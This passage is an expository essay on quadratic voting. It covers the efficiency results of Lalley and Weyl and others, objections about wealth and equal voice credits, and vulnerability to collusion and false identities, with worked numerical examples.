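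The mechanism also doesn't compensate losers, because a voter who expected compensation would exaggerate her loss. Tideman and Tullock give the example of a proposal to demolish someone's house and build a park. If the neighbours report a larger total gain than the owner's loss, she loses the house and gets nothing. They reply that majority rule could also confiscate property, and that a constitution could limit both. For instance, it might allow a proposal to take a house onto the ballot only if the proposal included reasonable compensation.

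## Why should the price of votes rise with the square?

Under a VCG mechanism, nobody knows in advance how much their influence will cost. Quadratic voting uses a fixed price list instead. The first vote costs 1, the second 3 more and the third 5 more, so v votes cost v² in total. People can also buy fractions of a vote.

Only Groves schemes guarantee both efficiency and strategy-proofness, and quadratic voting guarantees neither. How many votes a person should buy depends on how close she expects the result to be, and a small group can easily choose an inefficient outcome. Supporters of quadratic voting claim that large groups almost always choose the efficient outcome, even if the organisers know nothing about the voters.

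### Votes in proportion to value

Suppose a voter gains u from acceptance and thinks each extra vote has a probability p of changing the outcome (her marginal pivotality). Then v votes are worth puv to her and cost v². Each further vote is worth pu, while the cost of a further vote rises at the rate 2v. She should stop buying when the two are equal:

2v = pu, so v = pu/2.

If p is 0.2, Eli, who would lose 5 if the proposal passed, buys 0.5 votes against it and pays 0.25. The votes are worth 0.5 to him, so his net gain is 0.25. With 0.4 or 0.6 votes, it would be only 0.24. Dee buys 0.4 votes against, and Ana, Ben and Cy buy 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 votes in favour. The proposal fails by 0.9 votes to 0.6.

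If everyone uses the same p, the vote total is p/2 times the total value, so the efficient outcome wins even if that p is wrong. If all five voters thought p was 0.02, they would buy a tenth as many votes and still reject the proposal.

The group can also refund the money. In the version that Weyl analyses, each voter's payment is split equally among the others. Eli gets a quarter of the other four's 0.30, or 0.075. Unlike in a VCG mechanism, an equal refund doesn't tempt anyone to lie, because the others pay only for their own votes and Eli can't increase his refund by buying more or fewer.

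### Why not the cube?

The same calculation works for other prices. If v votes cost vᵏ, with k greater than 1, the voter stops buying when kvᵏ⁻¹ = pu. Her votes are then proportional to u^(1/(k−1)). They are proportional to u itself only if the exponent is 1, which requires k = 2.

The table shows what the five voters would do at different prices. It leaves out the factor that multiplies everyone's votes equally.

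| Price of v votes | Votes proportional to | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | u² | 14 | 41 | Reject |
| v² | u | 6 | 9 | Reject |
| v³ | square root of u | 4.15 | 4.24 | Reject |
| v⁴ | cube root of u | 3.70 | 3.30 | Accept |
| vᵏ, k very large | 1, whatever u is | 3 | 2 | Accept |

As k grows, everyone ends up buying one vote, which amounts to majority rule. As k approaches 1, the person who cares most decides alone. At k = 1.1, votes are proportional to the tenth power of u, so Eli buys more than nine times as many as Dee and about 165 times as many as Cy.

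Rejection is efficient here, so three of these prices give the right answer. But every price except the square gives the wrong answer for some group. At v⁴, someone who cares eight times as much buys only twice as many votes. Three voters at +1 therefore defeat one at −8 by 3 votes to 2, although acceptance has a total value of −5. At v^1.5, someone who cares twice as much buys four times as many votes, so one voter at −2 defeats three at +1 by 4 votes to 3, although acceptance has a total value of +1.

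Lalley and Weyl (2015) turned this into a general proof in *Quadratic Voting*. They consider any smooth price that is the same for both sides and rises at least as fast with each further vote. If the price isn't a multiple of the square, there must be two values for which people don't buy votes in proportion to those values. One can then put people with these two values on opposite sides, in numbers that give one side more total value and the other more votes. So only quadratic prices always produce the efficient outcome.

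The theorem assumes that everyone has the same p. Lalley and Weyl call this *price-taking*, by analogy with shoppers who treat the price of bread as given. The assumption seems reasonable in a large electorate, where one person's votes barely affect the chance of a tie, but it needs justification.

### Where the square came from

Posner and Weyl, in *Quadratic voting and the public good*, trace quadratic voting to two earlier proposals. In 1977, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard used quadratic payments to decide how much of a public good to provide, such as how many acres of park. They assumed that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Many other payment rules work under that assumption, so it gives no special reason to choose the square. In a 1980 paper that was never published, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser argued that the square was the only price that worked when people bought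 influence with an artificial currency and took its price as given. They also proposed a step-by-step procedure for cases where preferences are private, and conjectured that it would reach the best result.

Both proposals were about quantities, but most votes are between distinct options. Weyl had independently worked out a similar argument, and in 2012 he first proposed quadratic prices for yes-or-no decisions, under the name "quadratic vote buying". Soon afterwards, Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang reached a closely related mechanism by studying the expected-externality mechanism, which charges each voter the average loss their report causes the others. They found that in a large group whose values average zero, this charge becomes approximately quadratic.

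Suppose the others' total is equally likely to be anything from −100 to +100. A voter who reports +10 changes the outcome if that total is between −10 and 0. The chance of this is 5 per cent, and the others lose 5 on average when it happens, so her expected charge is 0.25. If she reports +20, she has a 10 per cent chance of changing the outcome, and the others lose 10 on average when she does, so her expected charge is 1. The charge quadruples because doubling her report doubles both her chance of changing the outcome and the others' average loss when she does.

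The square is therefore roughly what a voter would pay on average under a VCG mechanism when the result is likely to be close. But quadratic voting charges the square even when a close result is unlikely. According to Lalley and Weyl, the expected-externality charge looks nothing like a square when voters' values don't average zero, so they needed a separate argument for those cases.

### A balanced electorate

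Lalley and Weyl supplied that argument in a mathematical paper that drops the assumption of a shared p. In their model, voters' private values are drawn independently from a known distribution with a highest and a lowest possible value, and values close to these limits occur. Voters care only about the outcome and the money they spend.

The model also smooths the result, so a vote total near zero gives an outcome partway between rejection and acceptance, and the outcome shifts gradually toward acceptance as the total rises. Lalley and Weyl adopt this mainly for mathematical convenience, but suggest that it could represent a recount or a narrow winner who has to compromise with the losers.

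They proved that the model always has an equilibrium. Its form depends on whether the average value is zero. An average of exactly zero would be a coincidence in most votes, but the average might be close to zero when two candidates compete for the same voters.

In that case, everyone buys votes almost in proportion to her value, and the number she buys shrinks as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of voters. Suppose people buy b votes per unit of value. The sum of N independent values is typically about √N away from zero, so the vote total is typically about b√N away. The chance p that the total lands close enough to zero for one more vote to matter is then proportional to 1/(b√N). People buy votes in proportion to p, so b is also proportional to 1/(b√N). This makes b² proportional to 1/√N, and b proportional to N^(−1/4). If the electorate becomes sixteen times larger, each person buys half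 as many votes and pays a quarter as much.

The proportionality isn't exact, because a person who buys more votes slightly changes her own chance of affecting the result. This could favour one side even if the values average zero. Most of this part of the proof shows that any such bias becomes negligible compared with the random variation in voters' values.

### The extremist

Suppose the average value is positive, so that acceptance is almost certainly efficient in a large electorate. If everyone were sure that acceptance would win, its supporters would have no reason to buy votes. But if they bought almost none, any determined opponent could overturn the result for very little money.

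Suppose the most that anyone could lose from acceptance is $100, and that the smoothed zone around zero is very narrow. The supporters need a lead of about 10 votes, because an opponent would have to pay about $100 to cancel it. If they led by only 5, many opponents would pay the $25 needed to cancel the lead. Canceling a lead of 11 would cost $121, which is more than any opponent could lose, so the chance that an extra vote mattered would be almost zero. Supporters would then buy fewer votes, and the lead would shrink.

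So the lead settles near 10 votes, where only someone who stands to lose almost exactly $100 would overturn the result. Lalley and Weyl call her an *extremist*. Acceptance wins unless she is in the electorate. If she is, she buys about 10 votes and rejection wins, even though acceptance has the higher total value. Supporters buy their few votes only because she might be there, and those votes deter anyone less extreme from trying to overturn the result.

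The range of values that makes someone an extremist has a width of order 1/N². With N voters, the chance that at least one falls in that range is of order 1/N, so it drops to about a tenth when the electorate grows tenfold. Everyone else still buys votes in proportion to her value, but now only about 1/N each. With 10,000 voters and a lead of 10, a person with average value buys a thousandth of a vote, which costs her a ten-thousandth of a cent.

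Real people seem unlikely to make such a calculation. However, Weyl argues that voters who overestimate their chance of deciding the result would buy more votes and so deter extremists better. The equilibrium also depends on details of the model. If the smoothed zone is wide enough, extremists need not appear. If values near the limits are very rare, not just uncommon, the equilibrium takes a different form.

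### What has been proved

Lalley and Weyl measure *expected inefficiency* on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the group always chooses the efficient outcome, 1 if it always chooses the other one, and 0.5 if it tosses a coin. They prove that inefficiency falls to zero as the electorate grows, whether or not the average value is zero, in every equilibrium in which people with the same value buy the same number of votes. They also prove the approximate proportionality of votes to values and, if the threshold is sharp enough, the existence of the rare extremists.

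How fast inefficiency falls is less certain. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, write that they have shown it to fall generically at a rate of 1/N, but the main theorems about efficiency give no rate. When extremists exist, 1/N is well supported, because the wrong side wins almost only when one turns up. For a balanced electorate, Lalley and Weyl offer a formula only as a conjecture:

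inefficiency ≈ μ₃²/(16σ⁶N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the values and μ₃ is the average of their cubes. If a few people on one side care far more than anyone else, μ₃ is large. With σ = 1, μ₃ = 2 and 1,000 voters, the formula gives 0.00025, or 0.025 per cent. They also conjecture that large electorates have essentially only one equilibrium.

These results assume a limit on how much anyone can care. If the chance of finding someone with a value above x falls only as 1/x³, so that there is always a small chance of someone who cares enormously, Weyl's approximations suggest that inefficiency falls only as 1/√N. Even then, he estimates an inefficiency of only 0.058 per cent for an electorate the size of California's.

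Weyl and Bharat Chandar also solved the model numerically for smaller groups. They found that quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few percentage points of the possible benefit, while majority rule could lose nearly all of it. The theorems about very large electorates don't apply to such groups, so the case for quadratic voting there rests on calculations for particular distributions.

### More than two options

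Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, extended the result to any number of options. Voters can buy votes for or against each option. They pay in proportion to the sum of the squares of their votes on each option, so three votes for A and two against B cost 9 + 4 = 13 units. The mechanism divides each voter's payment equally among the other voters.

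The option with the most votes doesn't automatically win. If option j has a net total of Vⱼ votes, the group chooses option k with probability

e^(Vₖ) / Σⱼ e^(Vⱼ).

With two options, a lead of one vote gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of five gives 99.3 per cent. Because an extra vote always improves an option's chances a little, people keep buying votes. As the group grows, the total number of votes grows without limit instead of settling near 10, so eventually overturning the result alone would cost anyone more than it is worth to them. Eguia and colleagues, who include Lalley and Weyl, proved that the chance of choosing the efficient outcome approaches certainty in every equilibrium that treats voters alike. Each person's payment falls to zero as the group grows.

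If people could not vote against an option, there could be other equilibria in which the group chooses the wrong one. A voter who dislikes the favourite could oppose it only by supporting a rival, and she would have to guess which rival others would support.

The proof assumes that values are independent, that the options have different average values, and that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Eguia and colleagues warn that the mechanism may fail in small groups, or when voters collude or have correlated preferences. They don't recommend it as a democracy's main way of choosing between ideologies, because citizens are risk-averse and unequal in wealth. They think it would better suit shareholders, or the 300,000 member firms of the US Chamber of Commerce.

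### When nobody knows who is ahead

These theorems assume that the electorate is large and that everyone knows the distribution of values. But then everyone already knows which option is almost certainly efficient, unless the averages are equal, so it is unclear why the group should vote. Eguia and colleagues answer that the group still needs someone to make the choice, and that a person with that power might pick her own favourite. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't help a group that needs the vote to find out what people want.

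Weyl therefore considered electorates in which voters are unsure about the distribution itself. Each voter then treats her own opinion as evidence of what others think, so an opponent of the expected winner thinks a close result is more likely than the winner's supporters do. Weyl's example is the 2012 American presidential election, which Republicans expected to be closer than Democrats did.

The two sides then have different values of p. Suppose the supporters' values sum to 10 and the opponents' to 9, but the opponents think an extra vote is 20 per cent more likely to matter. They buy 10.8 votes for every 10 that the supporters buy, so the side with the smaller total value wins. The mistake can't become very large, because if the underdog won often enough to become the favourite, the bias would favour the other side.

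In Weyl's examples, inefficiency under quadratic voting was never more than 5 per cent, while under majority rule it was usually above 10 per cent and sometimes approached 100. In an example based on California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage, it was 4 per cent under quadratic voting and 47 per cent under majority rule. But majority rule did better when voters' values were symmetrically distributed around the unknown average. It was then fully efficient, while quadratic voting had an inefficiency of up to 2.2 per cent if the values and the average both followed a bell curve.

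The 5 per cent figure is the worst result in the cases Weyl tried, not an upper limit. He worked with approximations and did not prove his results fully. He is at least 90 per cent confident in the results he calls "claims" and about 75 per cent confident in his "conjectures". His analysis of uncertain distributions depends on one of the conjectures.

Goodman and Porter (2021), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, also object to the assumption that voters share the same p. Information is hard to get, and organised interest groups make it easier to get, so members of different groups could have different views of how much their votes matter. Goodman and Porter conclude that quadratic voting is no more likely than one person, one vote to promote efficiency.

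That conclusion seems too strong. The outcome doesn't change if both sides overestimate p by the same factor, and the wrong side wins only if the gap between their estimates outweighs the gap between their values. In the five-voter example, the supporters' values sum to 6 and the opponents' to 9, so the proposal passes only if the supporters' estimate of p is more than 1.5 times the opponents'. An interest group could produce such a gap in a close contest, but would find it much harder when one side has ten times as much at stake.

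### Voters who want the same thing

The voters discussed so far want different things, but voters can also share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. For example, the members of an online platform that issues a digital currency may all want the currency to remain stable but be unsure whether accepting a new kind of collateral would help. The platform then needs votes from the people who know most, who may not be the ones who care most.

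*Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, 2025) compares quadratic voting with *linear voting*, in which every vote costs the same. In the paper's model, people buy whole votes, and each person has a known chance of being right. In the basic version, the worse option always wins a tie.

Suppose two voters each gain 10 if the group chooses the better option. The expert is right 90 per cent of the time and the amateur 60 per cent. Under both linear and quadratic voting, there is an equilibrium in which the expert buys one vote and the amateur buys none. If instead the amateur buys one vote and the expert buys none, the expert expects 10 × 0.6 = 6. With two votes, she would overrule the amateur and expect 9 minus the cost. Under linear voting, two votes cost 2, which leaves her with 7, so she buys them and this is not an equilibrium. Under quadratic voting,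 they cost 4, which leaves her with 5, so she lets the amateur decide. Quadratic voting therefore has an extra equilibrium in which the group is right 60 per cent of the time instead of 90.

This example depends on how the group breaks ties. If it tossed a fair coin, the expert could raise the chance of success to 75 per cent by buying one vote. That would be worth 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 to her, so she would no longer leave the decision to the amateur. Benhaim and colleagues claim in an appendix that quadratic voting can still do worse under other tie-breaking rules. But for two voters, their conditions allow this extra equilibrium only if ties favour the worse option.

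Weyl was more optimistic about voters with a common goal. He argued that because people can express how confident they are, quadratic voting generally has some equilibrium that uses their information better than any equilibrium under one person, one vote. He noted that voters who have to pay might buy fewer votes and leave the expense to others, but he had yet to investigate this. His argument is compatible with the example of the expert and the amateur, because he was looking for the best equilibrium and Benhaim and colleagues found an additional bad one. Neither result shows which equilibrium a real group would reach.

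Free, equal votes can be hard to beat when everyone is about equally well informed. If three people are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently, their majority vote is right 64.8 per cent of the time. Benhaim and colleagues proved that with three equally informed voters, neither linear nor quadratic voting can do better. Buying votes can help a group of three only if its best-informed member is right more often than the majority vote.

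## Does wealth decide the outcome, and do equal credits fix that?

Until now, the five voters' numbers have stood both for dollars and for felt gains and losses. That works only if a dollar matters equally to all five. Suppose Ana is rich, and a dollar matters a tenth as much to her as to the others. Acceptance still improves her life by 1, but she would now pay $10 for it instead of $1. The supporters' offers add up to $10 + $2 + $3 = $15, against $9 from Dee and Eli, so the proposal passes even though its total felt value is still −3.

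Every mechanism that counts offers of money without adjusting for wealth has this problem. Under the VCG mechanism, Ana is pivotal and pays $4, which hurts her as much as 40 cents would hurt Eli. Under quadratic voting, if everyone thinks an extra vote has a 0.2 chance of changing the outcome, she buys one vote for $1 instead of a tenth of a vote for a cent. The proposal then passes by 1.5 votes to 0.9.

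The quadratic price makes large purchases expensive, since ten times as many votes cost a hundred times as much. In *Voting Squared*, Eric Posner and Glen Weyl calculate that a rich person would need more than $1 million to outvote a thousand poor people who spent $1 each. They also estimate that with €2.5 billion, Silvio Berlusconi, the billionaire former prime minister of Italy, could have bought only 50,000 votes, less than 0.2 per cent of the votes in an Italian general election.

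But the Berlusconi comparison assumes that ordinary Italians would buy about one vote each. Lalley and Weyl's theory predicts that people in large electorates usually buy tiny fractions of a vote. If 30 million Italians bought a thousandth of a vote each, they would have 30,000 votes in total, and Berlusconi could outvote them all. They would have reason to buy more if they expected him to attempt this. Quadratic pricing also restrains a wealthy class much less than a single billionaire, because a thousand rich people can each buy a few votes cheaply.

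### When rich and poor disagree

The philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher asked whether quadratic voting or majority rule chooses the outcome with more felt value. If a voter's felt gain is u and an extra dollar is worth b to her, she buys votes in proportion to u/b. An extra dollar is worth less to rich voters, so they buy more votes for the same felt gain.

This does no harm if rich and poor people divide over an issue in the same way. Everyone in a class has the same b, so the side with more felt value gets more of that class's votes. Both classes then favour the same side, and quadratic voting chooses correctly even though rich voters count for more.

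The result can be different if rich and poor voters disagree. Suppose a town has 80 poor voters who want a bus route and 20 rich voters who don't want it passing their houses. Each rich voter would lose 1 unit of felt value if the route were built, and money matters a tenth as much to them as to the poor voters. Together the rich voters would lose 20 units, but they would pay as much to stop the route as poor voters would pay to avoid losing 200. Whether building the route is the best decision depends on how much each poor voter would gain.

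| Felt gain of each poor voter | Decision with more felt value | Majority rule | Quadratic voting with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Between 0.25 and 2.5 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Above 2.5 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Laurence and Sher conclude that neither majority rule nor quadratic voting is always better. Majority rule fails when the poor majority barely cares about the outcome, while quadratic voting fails when that majority cares more in total than the minority but cannot afford enough votes to win.

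They also proved that no single price list for all voters can guarantee the outcome with more felt value. Prices that depended on wealth could do so. If a dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the wealth, organisers should charge each voter a share of her wealth, such as 0.01 per cent for one vote and 0.04 per cent for two. The first vote would then cost $1 for someone with $10,000 and $100 for someone with $1 million. *Voting Squared* similarly suggests basing prices on income.

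Laurence and Sher have doubts about their own solution. Somebody would have to decide how much a dollar matters at each level of wealth, which is partly a moral question, and many people might find any wealth test for voting offensive. Posner and Weyl reply that setting such prices would be about as difficult as designing an income-based tax, and easier than persuading a country to adopt quadratic voting.

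### Could the losers be repaid?

Posner and Weyl accept that the rich would have more influence than under majority rule, but deny that the rich could simply vote themselves other people's money. In an example from *Voting Squared*, a plan takes $1 from each of the poorest fifty people in every hundred and gives the $50 to the richest person. She would pay at most $49, which buys seven votes. The fifty could outvote her if each bought half a vote for 25 cents.

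However, if people buy votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose, the two sides tie at $50 each. If the plan also created a dollar of new wealth, so that the rich person received $51, it would pass. Laurence and Sher object that the result then depends on the extra dollar and not on who gets the other $50. A second vote on compensating the losers wouldn't help, because they would gain exactly what the winners would lose.

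The refunds compensate the losers a little. With a rich Ana, Eli pays 25 cents for his votes and gets back 32 cents, his quarter of what the other four paid. That leaves him 7 cents ahead on the voting, but the proposal costs him $5. *Voting Squared* adds that very poor people, who often don't vote now, would be paid whenever richer people bought influence, and might need the money more than a say over same-sex marriage. But in the theory, payments and refunds per person both shrink towards zero as the electorate grows, so in a large country the refunds would be worth almost nothing to the poor.

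Weyl has also argued that redistribution is a job for the tax system. If a government has already set the best possible income tax, an extra dollar does society as much good in a rich person's hands as in a poor person's, because the chance of becoming rich encourages people to earn more and pay more tax. Adding up willingness to pay would then give the right answer. Laurence and Sher doubt that any country is close to such a tax system. Even if one were, they say, a voting rule must also work in bad times and handle decisions too large for this reasoning to apply.

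The best reply is that the rich already influence politics through lobbying and campaign donations, and *Voting Squared* predicts that quadratic voting would reduce the value of both. Campaigns now spend money on swing voters because people who don't care much are easy to persuade. Under quadratic voting, such people would buy few votes, so winning them over would achieve little. The argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that lobbying would decline rather than continue alongside the buying of votes.

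### An equal say

Laurence and Sher's other objection would stand even if quadratic voting always chose the outcome with more felt value. They think major public decisions are legitimate only if citizens have an equal opportunity to influence them. If everyone were equally wealthy, quadratic voting would provide that opportunity, since anyone who bought fewer votes would have chosen to. With unequal wealth, each vote is a greater sacrifice for the poor. Someone too poor to buy any votes would be no better off than if the law barred them from voting.

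Laurence and Sher admit that majority rule doesn't guarantee equal opportunity either, because some people belong to permanent minorities. But they think it would be worse to write an advantage for the wealthy into the voting rule itself, because this would signal to poor citizens, in a way that the existence of lobbyists does not, that society doesn't care whether they have an equal say.

Posner and Weyl answer that freedom matters too. One person, one vote gives everyone a minimum of influence but also sets a maximum, so people who care intensely can't express that when they vote. They concede that their defence of voting with money doesn't persuade most people.

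Josiah Ober, a historian of ancient Greek democracy, bases his objection on what voting has meant to citizens since classical Greece. Posner and Weyl attribute three main claims to him. The first is that citizens have an equal interest in some matters, such as national defence, so there are no differences in intensity to count. The second is that unequal votes deny people equal respect, which can lead to civil strife. The third is that once people can legally pay for votes, they may lose their inhibitions about using money elsewhere in politics, including for bribery.

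Posner and Weyl doubt that interests are ever identical. Citizens disagree about when violence is justified and how dangerous other countries are, and some know more than others and could show it by buying more votes. On respect, they point out that formally equal rules can be deeply unequal in practice, as "separate but equal" was, while affirmative action treats people differently to make them more equal. That comparison supports buying votes with money only weakly, because affirmative action aims to help disadvantaged people, whereas a price in dollars favours people who already have an advantage. They take Ober's warning about bribery seriously and hope people would come to condemn collusion over votes as they condemn price-fixing between companies, but they say only small experiments could test this.

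### How to spend voice credits

Posner and Weyl say that Laurence, Sher and Ober all accept quadratic voting with voice credits. Laurence and Sher compare citizens to joint owners of a collection. One owner can't take an object just because she cares about it more, but the owners can agree on who gets which object.

Suppose a voter has B credits. Issue j matters uⱼ to her, and she thinks an extra vote on it has a chance pⱼ of changing the outcome. Casting vⱼ votes on it is worth pⱼuⱼvⱼ to her and costs vⱼ² credits. One more credit buys about 1/(2vⱼ) of a vote, so it is worth pⱼuⱼ/(2vⱼ). If a credit were worth more on one issue than on another, she would do better by moving credits to the first. Her best plan therefore makes a credit worth the same everywhere, which means casting votes in proportion to pⱼuⱼ. Since leftover credits are worthless, she spends them all:

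vⱼ = √B × pⱼuⱼ / √(Σₖ (pₖuₖ)²).

Suppose a voter has 100 credits, values a clinic at 4 and a library at 3, and expects both results to be equally close. Under quadratic voting, she casts 8 votes for the clinic and 6 for the library, which cost 64 + 36 = 100 credits. With an ordinary vote budget, where every vote costs the same, she would spend all her credits on the clinic. Quadratic pricing gives her a reason to show that the library matters to her three quarters as much as the clinic.

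But if she thinks an extra vote is twice as likely to decide the library as the clinic, the two products are in the ratio 4 to 6. She then casts about 5.5 votes for the clinic and 8.3 for the library, although she still cares more about the clinic. Organisers can read her priorities from her ballot only if she expects all the issues to be equally close.

### Who loses when everyone gets the same budget?

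Suppose Hal values the clinic at 40 and the library at 30, while two opponents, Ida and Jo, would each lose only 4 from the clinic and 3 from the library. Each of the three casts 8 votes on the clinic and 6 on the library. Hal loses the clinic vote 16 to 8 and the library vote 12 to 6, though he has five times as much at stake on each issue as his opponents combined. If the three were equally wealthy and paid with money, he would win both.

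Equal credits have a flaw similar to that of money. When voters pay with money under quadratic voting, a voter's influence depends on her felt value divided by how much a dollar matters to her. When they use credits, the divisor is how much a credit matters to her, and credits matter most to people who have a lot at stake on many issues. Some of them, though not all, will be poor. Someone who depends on the public clinic, the bus and the library has to split her credits among all three, while a rich neighbour who uses none of them can spend nearly all his credits on keeping the bus off his street.

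An equal budget also makes the result on one issue depend on what else is on the ballot. Suppose the original five voters each have 100 credits, and the ballot now also includes the library from the earlier example, which Ana, Ben and Cy each value at +4 and Dee and Eli each value at −1. It also includes the decoy, a third proposal that Dee and Eli each value at −6 and the others each value at +0.5. Everyone expects all the issues to be equally close.

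| Issues on the ballot | Votes for the original proposal | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proposal alone | 30 | 20 | Accept |
| Original proposal and library | 12.9 | 19.5 | Reject |
| Original proposal, library and decoy | 12.8 | 11.8 | Accept |

On a ballot with a single issue, voters spend all their credits on it, so quadratic voting with credits is the same as majority rule. Adding the library leads supporters to shift credits to it, and the efficient outcome wins. The inefficient outcome wins again, as it did with bonus votes, if the chair instead adds the decoy and opponents spend credits on that. The decoy fails, so a chair could use it without risk of having to carry it out.

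Letting people save credits would make any single ballot less important. *Voting Squared* suggests that voters could carry credits over from one election to the next. Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos later imagined giving Americans a stock of credits at 18, with regular top-ups, to spend in local, state and national elections. A voter could save up for the issues she cares about most, but she would have to guess what future ballots will contain.

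### Does the efficiency theorem carry over?

Georgescu and colleagues gave the first formal definition of quadratic voting with a fixed budget and more than two outcomes. Although their title includes "multiple-issue", they study a single election with one winner. Each voter can cast positive or negative votes on every outcome, as long as the squares of her votes add up to no more than her budget.

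They proved that this mechanism is "majority safe", meaning that an outcome can lose even if at least half the voters rank it first. In their example, two voters cast one vote each for one outcome, and a third casts three votes for the other. But credits have no use outside the election, so the two would have no reason to save theirs. If they also cast three votes each, they would win by 6 to 3. With two outcomes and voters who spend their whole budgets, the majority's preferred outcome always wins.

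Georgescu and colleagues also proved that adding an irrelevant option does not change which of two existing options does better, but their proof assumes that voters leave their votes on the existing options unchanged. With a fixed budget, someone who has used all her credits can vote on the new option only by taking credits from the existing ones, as Dee and Eli did when the decoy appeared.

They also show that a computer, given everyone's values and ballots, can check fairly quickly whether the ballots form an equilibrium. Passing this check doesn't mean the outcome is good.

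Georgescu and colleagues argue briefly, without a proof, that the efficiency results for quadratic voting with money carry over to credits. They reason that when people vote with money, each person's spending falls towards zero as the electorate grows, so in a large enough society even a small budget would cover it. But people stop buying votes with money because they want it for other things. They have no such reason to save credits, so they will spend the whole budget however large the electorate is.

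Hal's case shows that credits can't always produce the efficient outcome, even in a large electorate. If a third of the voters were like Hal and the rest like Ida and Jo, both proposals would fail however many people voted, although passing both would be efficient. Credits would still produce the efficient outcome if people with a lot at stake overall were no more likely to be on one side of an issue than on the other, much as money does when rich and poor people divide in the same way.

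Credits more plausibly achieve a weaker kind of efficiency, in which no other set of decisions could make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If all voters agree on how close each issue is, a given voter's felt values have the same weight on every issue, so the group's decisions maximise a weighted sum of everyone's felt values. In 2017, Posner and Weyl wrote that nobody had analysed whether even this efficiency survives when people vote strategically over a series of referendums with credits. Georgescu and colleagues studied a single election, so they did not settle the question. The efficiency theorem for quadratic voting therefore applies only to the version with money. Most critics of quadratic voting reject that version but accept the one with credits.

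## How much damage do collusion and false identities do?

Equal budgets limit a person's influence only if she has one account and votes independently. Under quadratic voting, ten votes cost 100 credits if one person casts them, but only 10 if ten people cast one each. Each extra vote from the same account costs more than the last, so spreading votes over more people or accounts lowers the total cost. Real voters can do this through *collusion*, coordinating their ballots for joint gain. One person can do it alone with *sybil identities*, multiple accounts that pass as different voters.

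Suppose Kim cares only about one project and Lou only about another. Each has 100 credits, enough for 10 votes on their own project. If they both split their credits evenly between the two projects, each project gets 2√50 votes, or about 14.1. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, prove that this even split is the best one and multiplies each colluder's voting power by √2. They studied Optimism, a blockchain organisation that pays projects for work that has already proved useful and that used quadratic voting in its first funding round. Optimism selects its voters in advance, and they can't split their credits between accounts, but they can still trade votes.

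Kim and Lou both have a reason to cheat. If Kim keeps the bargain and Lou spends all 100 credits on his own project, his project gets 17.1 votes and hers gets 7.1. But a larger pact can still benefit its loyal members when others cheat. If ten people with ten projects each promise 10 credits to every project, and only five keep the promise, a loyal member's project still gets 15.8 votes, compared with 10 without the pact. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) reports a similar result for a related scheme that matches donations.

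Someone with several accounts doesn't need to trust anyone. With 16 credits in one account, she has 4 votes. If she splits the same credits equally among four accounts, she has 2 votes in each, or 8 in total. If the organisers give each of the four accounts 16 credits, she has 16 votes. False identities are therefore especially effective when organisers give every account the same budget without checking who owns it.

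Even opponents can gain by colluding. Georgescu and colleagues consider deals that leave every vote total unchanged, cost no member more and cost at least one member less. In one example, five people cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an outcome, which sum to 3 and cost 157. If they cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead, the sum is still 3 but the cost is only 5. People can also swap votes across outcomes, and Georgescu and colleagues expect opportunities for this in almost any real vote, because people rarely have exactly the same priorities. Such deals don't change the result by themselves, but when people vote with credits, the colluders can spend what they save on more votes, at the expense of everyone outside the deal.

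### How large must a conspiracy be?

When people vote with money, colluders also buy more votes than they would alone. Suppose again that the five voters think an extra vote has a 0.2 chance of changing the outcome. Ana, Ben and Cy separately buy 0.6 votes in total and lose to Dee and Eli's 0.9. But each vote that Ana buys also benefits Ben and Cy. If all three decide how many votes to buy based on their joint gain of 6, each buys 0.6 votes, and the proposal passes by 1.8 to 0.9. Weyl points out that, in general, a group of M colluders buys M times as many votes as its members would separately. If Dee and Eli colluded too, they would double their votes, and the result would be a tie at 1.8 each.

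Ana has a strong reason to leave the group. Her 0.6 votes cost 36 cents, while the 0.1 votes she would buy on her own cost 1 cent. Going back to 0.1 would save her 35 cents and reduce her expected benefit by only 10 cents. Two people who collude under a VCG mechanism have no such reason to leave.

This temptation is weaker when one side is clearly ahead. In the earlier example of a lead of about 10 votes, one person acting alone would have to pay about $100 to overturn the result, which was also the most anyone could lose. Two people acting together could buy 5 votes each and pay only $25 each. Many people may stand to lose more than $25, even if hardly anyone would lose $100. Neither buyer wants to back out, because once one has bought 5 votes, the other's 5 decide the result.

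Weyl estimated how much collusion it would take to do serious damage in an electorate the size of California's. He assumed the worst case, in which the colluders have the strongest preferences on one side and know one another's values. He based the numbers on the state's 2008 referendum on gay marriage and allowed for a few people who care enormously.

| Who is cheating | Number needed to matter |
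|---|---|
| A group that nobody suspects and whose members keep their word | 3 to 7 people |
| A group that nobody suspects but whose members may defect, when one side is ahead | Nearly 100 people |
| A group that other voters expect | Roughly 1,000 people |
| One person with false accounts that nobody suspects | One to two dozen accounts |
| One person with false accounts that other voters expect | Hundreds of thousands of accounts |

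The damage from collusion depends heavily on how other voters react. If they suspect a conspiracy, they think a close result is more likely and buy more votes, so the conspirators have to buy more too. Weyl estimates that collusion among the 100 strongest opponents would then cause an inefficiency of about 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.058 per cent without collusion. Under a VCG mechanism, an honest voter has no reason to change her report even if she knows that others are colluding.

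Like Weyl's other estimates, these are heuristic approximations, and the numbers in the table also depend on how well the example fits. The reassuring figures hold only if voters judge the risk of collusion correctly or members of a group betray one another. Weyl admits that otherwise quadratic voting is hardly better than VCG. He expects the authorities to notice a group of 100, partly because the strongest opponents would be wealthy and opinionated. That may be true of a state referendum, but it is less likely in an online vote where nobody knows who the voters are.

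### Paying other people to vote

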